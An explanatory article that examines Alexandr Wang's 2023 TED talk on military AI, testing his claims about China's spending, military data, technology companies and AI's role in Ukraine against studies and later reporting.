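# Alexandr Wang's TED2023 talk "War, AI and the new global arms race"

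## Who gave the talk, and what does it argue?

"War, AI and the new global arms race" is a short talk that the American entrepreneur Alexandr Wang gave in April 2023 at TED, a conference in Vancouver. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems and has the US military among its customers. He argued that AI will transform war and that the United States has fallen behind China in military AI. To fix this, he said, the country needs better military data, and technology companies need to be more willing to work for the government.

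### Wang and Scale AI

Wang, born in January 1997, grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs. His parents, both physicists, worked at the national laboratory there. He dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded Scale AI in 2016 with Lucy Guo, a former colleague. Five years later investors valued the company at about $7 billion, which made Wang, at 24, the world's youngest self-made billionaire. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for more than $14 billion, and Wang left to become Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field, could leave humans disempowered or extinct, and he backed a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. In the 2023 talk he instead presented a rival state as the danger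 and didn't mention people losing control of AI.

Scale's original business is data labelling, which means marking up images, text or other data, largely by hand, so that an AI system can learn from them. Suppose an air force wants software that finds aircraft in satellite photographs. Workers draw a box round every aircraft in thousands of photographs and enter its type. The software starts by guessing, and after each guess the training program measures how far the guess is from the worker's box and adjusts the software slightly to reduce the error. With enough examples, the software can find aircraft in photographs that nobody has looked at. Time reported in July 2023 that Scale relied on more than 240,000 people for this kind of work, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines.

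Armed forces buy labelling because they collect far more data than their analysts can look at. In *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*, prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, Wang (2023) wrote that one Air Force surveillance programme was producing roughly 22 terabytes of data a day in 2017. He added that the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery had estimated that going through all of it would take more than 8 million analysts by 2027. Pictures from the internet are a poor substitute for training, since few show a tank from orbit or a ship on radar.

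Wang traces his interest in defence to a 2019 trip to China, made at an investor's invitation. He told the senators that on the trip he saw how fast China was advancing in computer vision (AI that recognises objects and changes in images and video) and how the state used it to suppress its population. When he returned, he made military work part of Scale's mission.

By the summer of 2023, Scale was doing a good deal of work for the US military. The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, had awarded it a $249 million deal in 2022 to develop machine-learning platforms. In July 2023 Wang told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that Scale was labelling data for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme. Time's report on the hearing also named the Air Force and the Pentagon's central AI office as clients, and noted that Wang had twice briefed the House's committee on the Chinese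 Communist Party. Scale was also helping the Pentagon recognise objects in satellite imagery, and had begun supplying an Army corps with Donovan, a product built on a large language model (LLM). LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Wang spoke in Vancouver a month before Donovan came out in May 2023, when Scale started selling language models to the military as well as labelled data.

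Scale's military contracts have since grown. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley outreach office, picked Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype that uses AI to plan large military operations faster. Scale was to build it with the weapons company Anduril and with Microsoft, starting at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Scale AI's announcement, *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), opens with a prediction that the first nation to bring AI fully into military decision-making will shape the century, which is close to the first premise of the TED talk. Scale got a $100 million Pentagon deal in September 2025. The Pentagon raised it to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

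### The session in Vancouver

TED2023 ran from 17 to 21 April. Tam, in *Reflections on TED2023*, counted about 1,800 attendees and 12 sessions of talks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who spoke in the same session as Wang, recalled in *TED, AI, and the test of time* (2024) that it was the first TED with AI as a central focus. Their session was probably on 18 April, the date given in TheTVDB's user-edited listing, *Alexandr Wang* (2024). TED lists the talk at 9 minutes 52 seconds and put the recording online in July.

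Wang spoke on the same morning as several other speakers on AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI showed new features of ChatGPT. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the audience that such systems are "shockingly stupid" about common sense, and Marcus called for an international regulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a late addition to the programme who has long argued that machines smarter than people would probably kill everyone, followed them. He said that even the six-month pause in AI development that many technologists were then demanding would not be enough. Wang spoke next, according to Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023). Within about twenty minutes, the audience heard Yudkowsky plead for AI development to stop and Wang plead for the United States to get military AI into use faster than its adversaries. The two talks were not replies to each other, and they raised different fears: Yudkowsky's was about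 the technology itself, whoever builds it, while Wang's was that adversaries would get it first.

### What Wang said

Wang opens *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race* with a list of weapons and attacks: swarms of lethal drones that recognise faces, armed robots that are nearly impossible to defeat, supersonic fighter jets with no pilot, cyberattacks on ports, faked videos that swing presidential elections, and attacks on satellites. He calls them all "super intelligent", but he uses the term loosely, since a drone can recognise a face without anything like the intellect Yudkowsky had warned about minutes earlier.

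From there he turns to Los Alamos and his parents, and the childhood memory leads into the main premise. The atomic bomb showed in the Second World War that the country which integrates a new technology into its forces fastest and most effectively wins, and Wang sees no reason why AI should be different. But in this race, he goes on, the United States is already behind. China leads in computer vision. In LLMs the Chinese are "fast followers". And China spends ten times as much as the United States on military AI, once one adjusts for the size of the two military budgets. (The adjustment is easy to lose. *La synthèse 2023* (2023), a French delegation's digest of the conference, has Wang saying that China's whole budget for defence technology is ten times the American one.)

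Wang gives two reasons why the United States is behind. The first concerns what he calls data supremacy, which means having more and better usable military data than an adversary. The US has the world's largest fleet of military hardware, but most of the data from it is discarded or sits unusable on hard drives. Wang argues that commanders need to learn to treat data as a military asset, a point he says he heard from Lieutenant General Richard Coffman, then deputy commander of the Army command responsible for modernisation. The second reason is that American technology companies have largely avoided government contracts because their leaders came to see such work as taboo.

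Wang uses Ukraine as his example of what AI can do in a war. He argues that although Ukraine has far fewer troops and aircraft and far less money than Russia, it has held out through "AI overmatch", his term for a decisive military advantage gained through AI. He credits drones, AI-based targeting and image analysis, and Javelin anti-tank missiles. Scale also contributed by using its software to assess battle damage to buildings in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Dnipro from imagery and giving away the resulting dataset. Wang predicts that AI will be the dominant force in warfare within ten years.

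Wang then turns to disinformation. Tools like ChatGPT let anyone, anywhere, produce realistic text, images, audio and video at little or no cost, and he expects this output to become nearly impossible to identify when bot-run social media accounts spread it. He cites Chinese campaigns around elections in Taiwan and a Russian deepfake (a realistic fabricated video) in which President Zelensky of Ukraine appeared to call on his troops to surrender. That video was easy to identify as fake, but future ones may not be. Wang says the United States is also making the problem worse, with microtargeted advertising, bots and deepfakes of politicians.

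The talk then turns to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. According to TwinMind's *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, a machine-made outline of the recording, Wang argues that the bomb has deterred nuclear war for more than six decades because the stakes were too high. He says AI changes the calculation, and nobody knows how to determine whether America's AI is better than its adversaries'. But AI is clearly only as powerful as the data behind it, he argues, so data is the new ammunition and the country should invest properly in data infrastructure and in preparing its data.

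Wang ends by appealing to others in his profession. He tells them that much of what the technology industry calls a mission is frivolous, but that this one matters. He finds it shocking that most American AI companies have chosen not to support national security. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) quoted the closing lines, "The AI war will define the future of our world" and, after a warning against letting an authoritarian regime rise, "We must fight for the world we want to live in."

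### The argument as premises and a conclusion

A ten-minute talk leaves steps out. With the missing ones filled in, the argument comes to something like this:

1. The country that integrates a new military technology fastest and most effectively wins.
2. AI is such a technology, and within ten years it will be the dominant force in warfare.
3. China is ahead of the United States in military AI.
4. The United States is behind because it wastes its military data and because its technology companies avoid government work.
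5. AI is only as powerful as its data, so the side with better military data will have better military AI.
6. Better military AI would deter adversaries, as the atomic bomb did (implied).
7. It would be very bad for an authoritarian state to win an AI war or to dominate through the threat of one (mostly implied).
8. Therefore the United States should invest in military data infrastructure, and American technologists should commit themselves to national security.

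Wang's company, Scale, sells much of what the talk's conclusion recommends. Wang is open about this connection and describes the company's Ukraine project on stage. He may be right about the value of his product, but the connection is a reason to check which steps of his argument he supports and which he only states.

Wang generally gives evidence for his claims about the current situation but very little for his claims about cause and effect. He supports his claim that China is ahead with three comparisons and a number, though he concedes with the phrase "fast followers" that the United States led in LLMs, and by December he was telling the Senate forum so directly. He also gives figures for troops, aircraft and spending in the Ukraine passage and cites real cases of disinformation.

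Wang bases his rule that whoever integrates new technology fastest wins on a single war and a single weapon. He then shifts the burden of proof by saying there is no reason to expect AI to differ. He plainly thinks the rule can stand by itself, because Time reported that he gave it to the House subcommittee that July in almost the same words.

The evidence for the two causes is weaker still. Wang gives no figure for how much military data goes to waste, and he names no company that has turned the Pentagon down. Coffman's reported view is about what commanders ought to know, not how much data the services throw away. Wasted data could explain why the United States trails China only if the Chinese military wastes less of its own, and Wang offers no comparison. His only reason for ranking data above computing power or engineering talent is his assertion that in an AI war "everything boils down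 to data".

The remedy is vague in the talk and became more concrete later. In December 2023 Wang asked Congress for $500 million to turn government data into datasets that AI can learn from, including $300 million for the Pentagon. He also asked for a target of making all Pentagon data usable in this way within ten years. That might improve a system for spotting aircraft, but it is much harder to see how it would help against disinformation. Video Highlight's *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, another machine-made outline, presents investment in data infrastructure as the answer to fakes, whereas TwinMind's outline lists the same investment under deterrence. Neither includes an explanation of how the investment would work. One could train a detector on a large number of labeled fakes, but that would require data from social media platforms, and the recordings on the military's forgotten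 hard drives would not help. A detector would also be of little use if fakes become nearly impossible to identify, as Wang expects.

Wang admits that nobody knows how to tell whose AI is better, so it is not obvious how he can know that the United States is behind. He could reply that he is comparing observable things, such as spending and performance at recognising images, and that the uncertainty is about how whole military systems would do against each other in a war. That seems fair, but it means his claim that China is ahead is about resources and technical capabilities, while his premise that the fastest integrator wins is about how well armed forces use them.

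## Is China ahead in military AI, as the talk says?

Wang's claim that China is ahead rests on three comparisons. The weakest, though it sounds the firmest, is that China spends ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI as the United States does. The figure comes from a serious study, but the comparison includes drones and other autonomous vehicles for China but not for the United States. Counting them for both countries reduces the ratio to a little over two, and in dollars the Pentagon then spends about as much as China or more.

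### Where "10 times" comes from

Wang gives no source for the figure in the talk, but his written testimony to the House subcommittee three months later includes the numbers used to calculate it. The testimony puts AI spending by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, at $1.6–2.7 billion out of a military budget of $178 billion, and the Pentagon's at $0.8–1.3 billion out of $693 billion.

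AI took 0.90–1.52% of the Chinese budget and 0.12–0.19% of the American one. Dividing the low Chinese share by the low American share gives 7.8, and dividing high by high gives 8.1, so the ratio is about 8. Dividing the lowest Chinese share by the highest American share gives about 5, and dividing the highest Chinese share by the lowest American share gives about 13. Ten is within that range, but there is no particular reason to choose it. Wang may have rounded 0.90% to 1% and 0.12% to 0.1%, which would give ten.

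Most of that 8 comes from the difference in size between the two budgets. By Wang's figures, the PLA spent about twice as many dollars on AI as the Pentagon did, out of a budget about a quarter as large. If the two had spent the same amount on AI, the "adjusted" figure would still have been about 4.

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Wang dates the tenfold gap to 2020 and cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers behind the study, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies issued between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts, for everything from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms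 such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", which gave 523 hits. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts where "learning" meant military education, leaving 343, or 1.9% of the equipment contracts.

Fedasiuk and colleagues used some guesswork to convert the 1.9% share of contracts into a sum of money. China last published a breakdown of its military budget for 2017, when 41% went on equipment. They assumed the proportion still held in 2021, which gave about $86 billion for equipment out of an official budget of $209 billion. They then took 1.9% of that and got $1.6 billion.

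This is a reasonable way to estimate a secretive military's spending, but the result is very rough. The 1.9% is a share of the number of contracts, and contracts vary enormously in size. Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price. The cheapest was a $1,300 alarm system, the most expensive was a $3 million platform for managing drone data, and the average was about $240,000. The priced contracts total about $49 million, so the $1.6 billion estimate is more than thirty times what the researchers could add up.

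They call the $1.6 billion estimate a floor, because the most expensive programmes are probably secret and because much AI spending goes on research, which procurement notices mostly miss. About a quarter of the notices they collected were classified. They also found that about one in 20 public equipment contracts from the PLA's five main service branches (excluding its research institutes and state-owned suppliers) involved AI. Applying that share to the whole equipment budget would give $4.3 billion. But if AI contracts tend to be smaller than other equipment contracts, even $1.6 billion could be too high.

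The upper figure, $2.7 billion, is CSET's earlier estimate of the most that China could have spent on defence-related AI research in 2018. CSET warned that the true amount was "possibly much less". The range therefore runs from a minimum based on equipment contracts to a maximum for research two years earlier. Fedasiuk and colleagues combined the two figures themselves, so the mismatch isn't Wang's fault.

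Wang also made a small error of his own. CSET calculated the $1.6 billion as 1.9% of 41% of the Chinese budget, which is about 0.78% whatever the size of the budget. Wang divided it by $178 billion instead of the $209 billion CSET used, and so got 0.90%. Correcting this lowers the ratio of the low estimates from 7.8 to just under 7.

Even so, CSET's estimate was much better than an earlier figure of $70 billion for Chinese AI spending, which had no published evidence behind it. If all of that had been military spending, it would have equaled a third of the PLA's official budget.

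### Counting the same things on both sides

The study that Wang cites for the tenfold gap concluded that the two militaries spend about the same on AI. In its summary, CSET calls the PLA's investment "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". In his December statement, Wang quotes the study's warning that PLA advances will create new vulnerabilities for American forces and calls the findings a wake-up call, but he doesn't mention the rough equivalence.

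Wang gets a tenfold gap and CSET gets parity from the same study partly because Wang compares shares and CSET compares dollars. The Chinese and American figures also cover different things. The Chinese count includes autonomy as well as AI, and 121 of the 343 contracts, or 35%, were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, most of them aircraft. American analysts usually count autonomy separately, so the Pentagon figure of $0.8–1.3 billion leaves it out. Fedasiuk and colleagues say so in a note, and in the main text they give a further $1.7–3.5 billion that the Pentagon spent on unmanned and autonomous systems. Wang used only the $0.8–1.3 billion figure.

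Adding the two gives the Pentagon $2.5–4.8 billion, and the sum changes a good deal:

| What the Pentagon figure covers | Pentagon share of budget | PLA share of budget | Ratio, low to low and high to high | Ratio at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only (Wang's inputs) | 0.12–0.19% | 0.90–1.52% | about 8 | 5 to 13 |
| AI plus unmanned and autonomous systems | 0.36–0.69% | 0.90–1.52% | 2.2 to 2.5 | 1.3 to 4.2 |

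Taking the vehicles out of the Chinese figure would also fix the mismatch. Removing 35% of the $1.6 billion leaves about $1 billion, or 0.58% of Wang's $178 billion, which is three to five times the American share. That assumes vehicle contracts cost about as much as the others, and they may well cost more. There is also some doubt about how much AI is in any of these vehicles. Nearly all the Chinese ones have "intelligent" in their descriptions, but Fedasiuk and colleagues say the nature of this intelligence is unclear, and some may be ordinary remote-controlled drones.

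A fair version of Wang's claim is that around 2020 China probably spent a larger share of its military budget on AI than the United States did, perhaps two to five times as large.

### What a share of the budget can show

Comparing the shares of military budgets spent on AI is reasonable. A share shows how much priority a military gives AI over other things it could buy, and a country trying to catch up quickly might shift its spending before it has much to show for it. A dollar also buys more in China than in America, which distorts comparisons in dollars, but dividing Chinese AI spending by the Chinese military budget largely cancels the distortion.

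The share of a military budget spent on AI doesn't measure capability. A country that spent $50 million of a $1 billion military budget on AI would have a share of 5%, more than 25 times the Pentagon's on Wang's inputs, but its AI programme would still be tiny. This limitation matters more for software than for most military goods. A program that finds ships in satellite images costs about as much to develop for a small navy as for a large one, so total spending matters more than the share.

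Wang also introduces the ratio with the words "they're outspending us", which most listeners would take to be about amounts of money rather than proportions. His other figures don't clarify this. Time reported that at the July hearing he told lawmakers China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools. He may have meant a different comparison, the one in his December statement between the $14.75 billion the Chinese government was on course to spend on AI in 2023 and the $5.5 billion President Biden had requested for the following year. That ratio is 2.7, but both figures cover whole governments, so they are weak evidence about the military.

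### Computer vision

Wang offers no evidence in the talk that China leads in computer vision, but he does in the later statement. He cites a 2022 worldwide contest to detect objects in aerial images, in which Chinese companies and universities took first, second, fourth and fifth place. That would be quite relevant to military work, but his footnote doesn't support the claim. It links to the rankings for COCO, a standard test that uses everyday photographs of things like dogs, chairs and bicycles. In an aerial image, an aircraft may be a small smudge pointing in any direction, and software that does well on street scenes can do badly on such pictures.

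If the contest went as Wang says, it still shows that Chinese teams are very good at this kind of problem when they work on a shared set of images, since taking four of the top five places is unlikely to be luck. But it is weak evidence about the systems the two militaries use, because a company with secret Pentagon work has little reason to enter a public contest.

By December Wang had also narrowed the claim to a Chinese edge in computer vision, "notably facial recognition". A lead there would be unsurprising, since China has so many surveillance cameras and so few limits on using them. But recognising faces is very different from recognising missile launchers on radar, and *Harnessed Lightning* gives reasons to doubt that China leads in the second task. The PLA was buying AI for intelligence and surveillance, which accounted for nearly one in five of the AI contracts. Yet Fedasiuk and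 colleagues found that it had struggled to get some of the data its weapons need, such as radar signatures for recognising targets, partly because it has so little operational experience. They also report that the PLA regards the United States as a role model in developing AI, which would be surprising if China were well ahead.

### Language models

The talk was more accurate on LLMs, where Wang called the Chinese "fast followers". In December he told the Senate forum that China had produced 130 LLMs, about 40% of the world's total, but the number of models is weak evidence of their quality.

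Three years later the description still fits, though how closely China follows depends on the test. On general benchmarks the gap is small. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous twelve months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* measured the gap in time instead, at four months for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

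The gap was much wider when governments tested models on cyberattacks, which are closer to military use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, judged it likely to be the most capable Chinese model and noted that Moonshot claims it performs comparably to the best American ones. American and British government institutes then tested it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete working attack from a given software vulnerability. According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

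One likely reason for the difference is that strong models score similarly on general benchmarks once they can all answer most of the questions, while a harder test separates them. The cyber result seems more relevant to a talk about war, especially one whose opening list of dangers includes cyberattacks on ports. But it covers only one model and one skill, and a lead of a few months among companies is limited evidence about armies, since a military that takes two years to approve new software could lose the benefit of a four-month lead.

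### Spending since the talk

The figures behind "10 times" describe 2020, and American spending has grown a lot since. In his December statement, Wang put the Pentagon's AI request for 2024 at $1.8 billion, which is above the range he used for 2020. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, later told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. If Scharre counts roughly the same things as Wang, the American share has risen at least fivefold and is now about the same as China's share in 2020, based on Wang's figures.

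The Trump administration then asked for far more. Its 2027 budget request includes over $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, most of it for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon set up DAWG in late 2025 to take over from Replicator, a struggling programme meant to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. DAWG is also working on software that can direct many different drones at once. Its 2026 budget was $225.9 million, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The 2027 request is more than a quarter of China's official military budget for 2021, though much of the money would buy airframes and maintenance rather than AI.

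Congress looks very unlikely to provide the $54.6 billion. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets both chambers pass budget measures by simple majority. The administration wanted a total of $350 billion for defence through that procedure. By August, three of the four congressional committees that handle defence spending had drafted their bills, and none had taken up this part of the request. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) listed DAWG first among the biggest likely losers.

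In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). A few days later Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

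The House Appropriations Committee has proposed $1 billion for DAWG, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes an additional $3 billion, spread across the armed services. Both are drafts, and in early December Congress had not yet settled the final budget. Even if DAWG got both sums, it would have less than a tenth of what the administration asked for, though almost 18 times its 2026 budget.

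Nobody outside China can do the same accounting for the PLA or update Wang's ratio, because China publishes no total for military AI and its official budget leaves out several large categories of military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's total military spending for 2020 at $252 billion, well above the $178 billion in Wang's testimony. Chinese spending on military AI may have grown as fast as American spending since then, or faster.

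## Do data and technology companies decide who wins, as the talk says?

Wang is right that military AI needs data and that the Pentagon handles its own badly, but that doesn't show that data decides who wins. He later also blamed slow purchasing and weak testing, and in Ukraine, his main example, other things explain much of what he credits to AI. His complaint about technology companies was only half true in 2023 and is now outdated. The leading American AI developers now sell to the Pentagon, and the unresolved dispute is over who may limit how the Pentagon uses their products.

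### From a recording to a working system

Suppose the Army wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite radar images. Someone has to store the images and record where and when the satellite took them. Labellers mark the launchers, engineers train a model on the marked images, and testers try the model on images it hasn't seen, ideally from other places and seasons. The Army can then put the model into the software its analysts use, and their corrections become new training examples. A failure at any step can stop the project, for instance if nobody labels the images or a good model never gets security approval.

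Wang thinks the United States fails at an early step, making use of the data it already has. In July 2023 he told the House subcommittee that the Pentagon creates more than 22 terabytes of data a day, "most of which is wasted", as Defense Daily reported. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* traced the incorrect number to a 2017 meeting where an Air Force general had given it for Air Force surveillance systems alone. Scale confirmed that it had relied on an article that wrongly applied the number to the whole Pentagon, and by December Wang was attributing it correctly. The mistake understated the Pentagon's output, so it doesn't weaken his case much.

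His other number, the 8 million analysts needed to go through all satellite imagery by 2027, is about six times the number of people on active duty in the US forces. That is a good reason to want software that analyzes images. But having too many images to review is a different problem from having too few examples to train a model on. A satellite can send down a million images of empty desert without making a model any better at finding launchers. Scale AI (2022), describing its own work tracking Russian forces, listed launchers among the objects with few real-world observations and said models need tens of thousands of observations in varied conditions. Saving every recording would help only if the recordings showed the right objects, and two decades of drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan presumably contain no Chinese launchers.

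China has this problem too, and probably worse, given the PLA's shortage of combat data. Combs's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data* reports that Wang told a Washington audience in June 2025 that the United States has "much more" military data than China, but in fragments. He also said that China was ahead on data, apparently meaning data of all kinds, which the Chinese state gathers with less concern for privacy. He is therefore claiming that the United States has more military data but uses it less well, though he still offers no comparison.

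### What the Pentagon has done about its data

Wang has proposed two remedies besides the $300 million he asked Congress for. In July 2023 he backed a central repository for the Pentagon's data. In 2025 he suggested a national data reserve, which would treat data as a resource like petroleum and start with national security data.

The Pentagon already had a kind of central repository, Advana, which it built in response to a 2017 law. By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 systems. The Air Force's surveillance systems, at 22 terabytes a day, would take eight years to produce that much. But Advana was built around subjects such as finance, logistics and readiness, and few of its records would help train a model to recognise a tank.

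The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found that the office running Advana had no checks to ensure that data arrived accurate and complete. The office had connected 78 of 387 non-financial systems without the required data-sharing agreements, and it didn't tell the systems' owners when a transfer failed. Officials blamed staff shortages and said they hadn't thought the rules applied to every system. The Pentagon rejected or failed to fully address ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations. A senior official also told DefenseScoop that a separate review of Advana's controls for fiscal 2025 was "adverse".

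The audit supports Wang's account of the problem more than his solution. The Pentagon had put an enormous amount of data in one place, but the auditors heard of only a few cases in which senior leaders routinely used the non-financial data.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered a restructuring of Advana, set out in *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) from the Department of War, as the administration has also called the Pentagon since September 2025. One of Advana's three successors, the War Data Platform, is meant to give AI applications across the military standard access to data. Andrew Mapes of the Pentagon's AI office told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that Advana had accumulated many tools that may not have served the whole department.

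On the same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy that reads much like the TED talk, with phrases such as "AI arms race" and "overmatch". The strategy (Department of War, 2026) gives the department's components 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, and any office that refuses a data request from the AI office must justify itself within seven days. The AI office has stronger powers than before, but a 2021 order had already called for the catalogues, and Defense One counted this as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. Hegseth also disagrees with Wang on a major point, writing that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating AI.

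### Is data the main limit?

Wang gives data a smaller role in longer appearances. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he calls AI a "three-variable equation" of algorithms, computing power and data. He had in mind the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which he judged to be on par with the best American ones although their makers had far less computing power. A month later he rated America ahead on computing power, China ahead on data, and the two level on algorithms, and called the overall race "neck and neck". His claim in the TED talk that everything boils down to data would imply that China was ahead overall.

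Those three variables determine how good a model is. Whether soldiers get to use it also depends on buying and testing, and Wang complains about both. In December 2023 he told the senators that the Pentagon starts planning its budget about 18 months before the president submits it to Congress. ChatGPT came out too late for the 2024 plan, so that plan had no money specifically for buying LLMs. He asked for $200 million for putting AI into use "within each of the military services". Read literally, that means $200 million for each of the Pentagon's five services, or $1 billion in total, which is more than three times what he wanted for its data.

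Others also put much of the blame on purchasing. C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) reports that witnesses at Wang's House hearing said it slowed military AI. Federal officials later told GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, that they struggled to find technical experts to judge bids and that the costs of AI were hard to understand, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

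Wang and the Pentagon now differ on testing. Wang asked for $100 million for it and wants stricter tests for riskier systems, so a system that chooses targets would face much harder tests than one that files expenses. In his strategy, Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Yet only a month earlier, GAO had found that the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general fell short of leading practice, as reported in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Wang says the country that integrates a technology "most rapidly and effectively" wins, but speed and effectiveness can conflict, because an army that skips tests will get its software sooner and know less about when it fails.

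Nobody has measured which of these limits matters most, and the answer probably depends on the system. Labelled data may well be the main constraint on recognising rare military objects. An LLM has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so the military's main problem is more likely to be getting permission to run it on a classified network and connecting it to useful systems.

### Ukraine up to April 2023

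Wang begins his case for "AI overmatch" by comparing the Russian and Ukrainian militaries. He says Russia had spent an estimated $65 billion on its military and had over 900,000 troops and 1,300 aircraft, while Ukraine had spent $6 billion and had 200,000 troops and 130 aircraft. By those figures, Russia had spent about eleven times as much and had more than four times as many troops and ten times as many aircraft.

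But these figures predate the war. Ukraine mobilised quickly and had about 700,000 people under arms by the summer of 2022. By the time of the talk, the United States alone had committed roughly $35 billion in military aid, nearly six times the Ukrainian budget that Wang cites. The mobilisation and the aid leave much less to be explained by AI.

The Javelin missile, which entered American service in 1996, differs from the other technologies Wang credits because it has not learned anything from data. The gunner locks it on to the heat image of a tank, and the missile follows that image. In the war's first year, human pilots watching video feeds flew most of the drones over Ukraine. Artillery caused a large share of the deaths. In a study of the war's first months for RUSI, a London defence institute, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues concluded that massed fire from two artillery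 brigades had blunted the attack on Kyiv. Ukraine's allies also supplied intelligence that it could not have collected itself.

Wang has good evidence that AI was useful in Ukraine but very little that it was decisive. AI software helped sort satellite images and combine reports into lists of targets, and the chief executive of the data company Palantir claimed in early 2023 that his firm was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, and even if true, it wouldn't show that AI was decisive, because hitting a target still required a gun in range and shells to fire.

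### Scale's dataset

Scale's own contribution, a dataset, was more modest than its place in the talk suggests. Wang introduces the dataset just after saying that AI is "proving invaluable" for defending Ukrainian cities against missiles and drones, but it records damage after an attack. It covers over 2,000 square kilometres of Kyiv, Kharkiv and Dnipro and about 370,000 structures, of which 1,000, or 0.3%, were missing from other open datasets.

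When Scale announced the project in March 2022, it planned to include aircraft detections, but after a rush of requests it concentrated on building damage. Shands Pickett, a Scale executive, said in Defense One's *How AI Could Predict The Damage to Ukraine from Russian Missiles* (2023) that the company bought images of the three cities and compared them over time. The aim was to assess damage faster than people on the ground could report it, not to find targets. Pickett believed that the Ukrainian military was using the data for real-time damage assessment, because people had downloaded it some 200,000 times. Three months later Wang told TED that the number was over 2,000. One of them may have misspoken, or they may have been counting different things. Download counts also don't show who used the data or what for.

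Scale describes the labelling process for a sister dataset, *Mariupol Damage Identification*. Software first removes the parts of the image with no buildings. A labeller then draws a rough box round each building, and a tool turns the box into an outline of the roof. The labeller uses the state of the roof to grade the building as undamaged, damaged or destroyed. This is quick, as it must be for more than 81,000 structures, but a block of flats with its front blown off and its roof intact would count as undamaged.

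### The war since, and the ten-year prediction

AI has become much more important in Ukraine since the talk. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* identifies six main uses and judges that autonomy, including navigation without GPS, has advanced the most. Autonomy is valuable largely because of jamming. A piloted drone often loses its radio link near the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone is low. A person still chooses the target, but if the pilot can lock on before the link drops, software can steer the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar, also of CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates an army needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These are rough field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would matter a lot.

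It is easy to read too much into some of the other numbers. OECD's *Ukrainian Military AI System DELTA Enables Destruction of Over 130,000 Enemy Targets* (2025), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives that total for two months. DELTA, Ukraine's shared system for battlefield information, uses AI to detect enemy equipment and help with reporting. The total seems to count hits that the system verified. It doesn't show how many of the targets AI found, or how many Ukraine would have hit without it.

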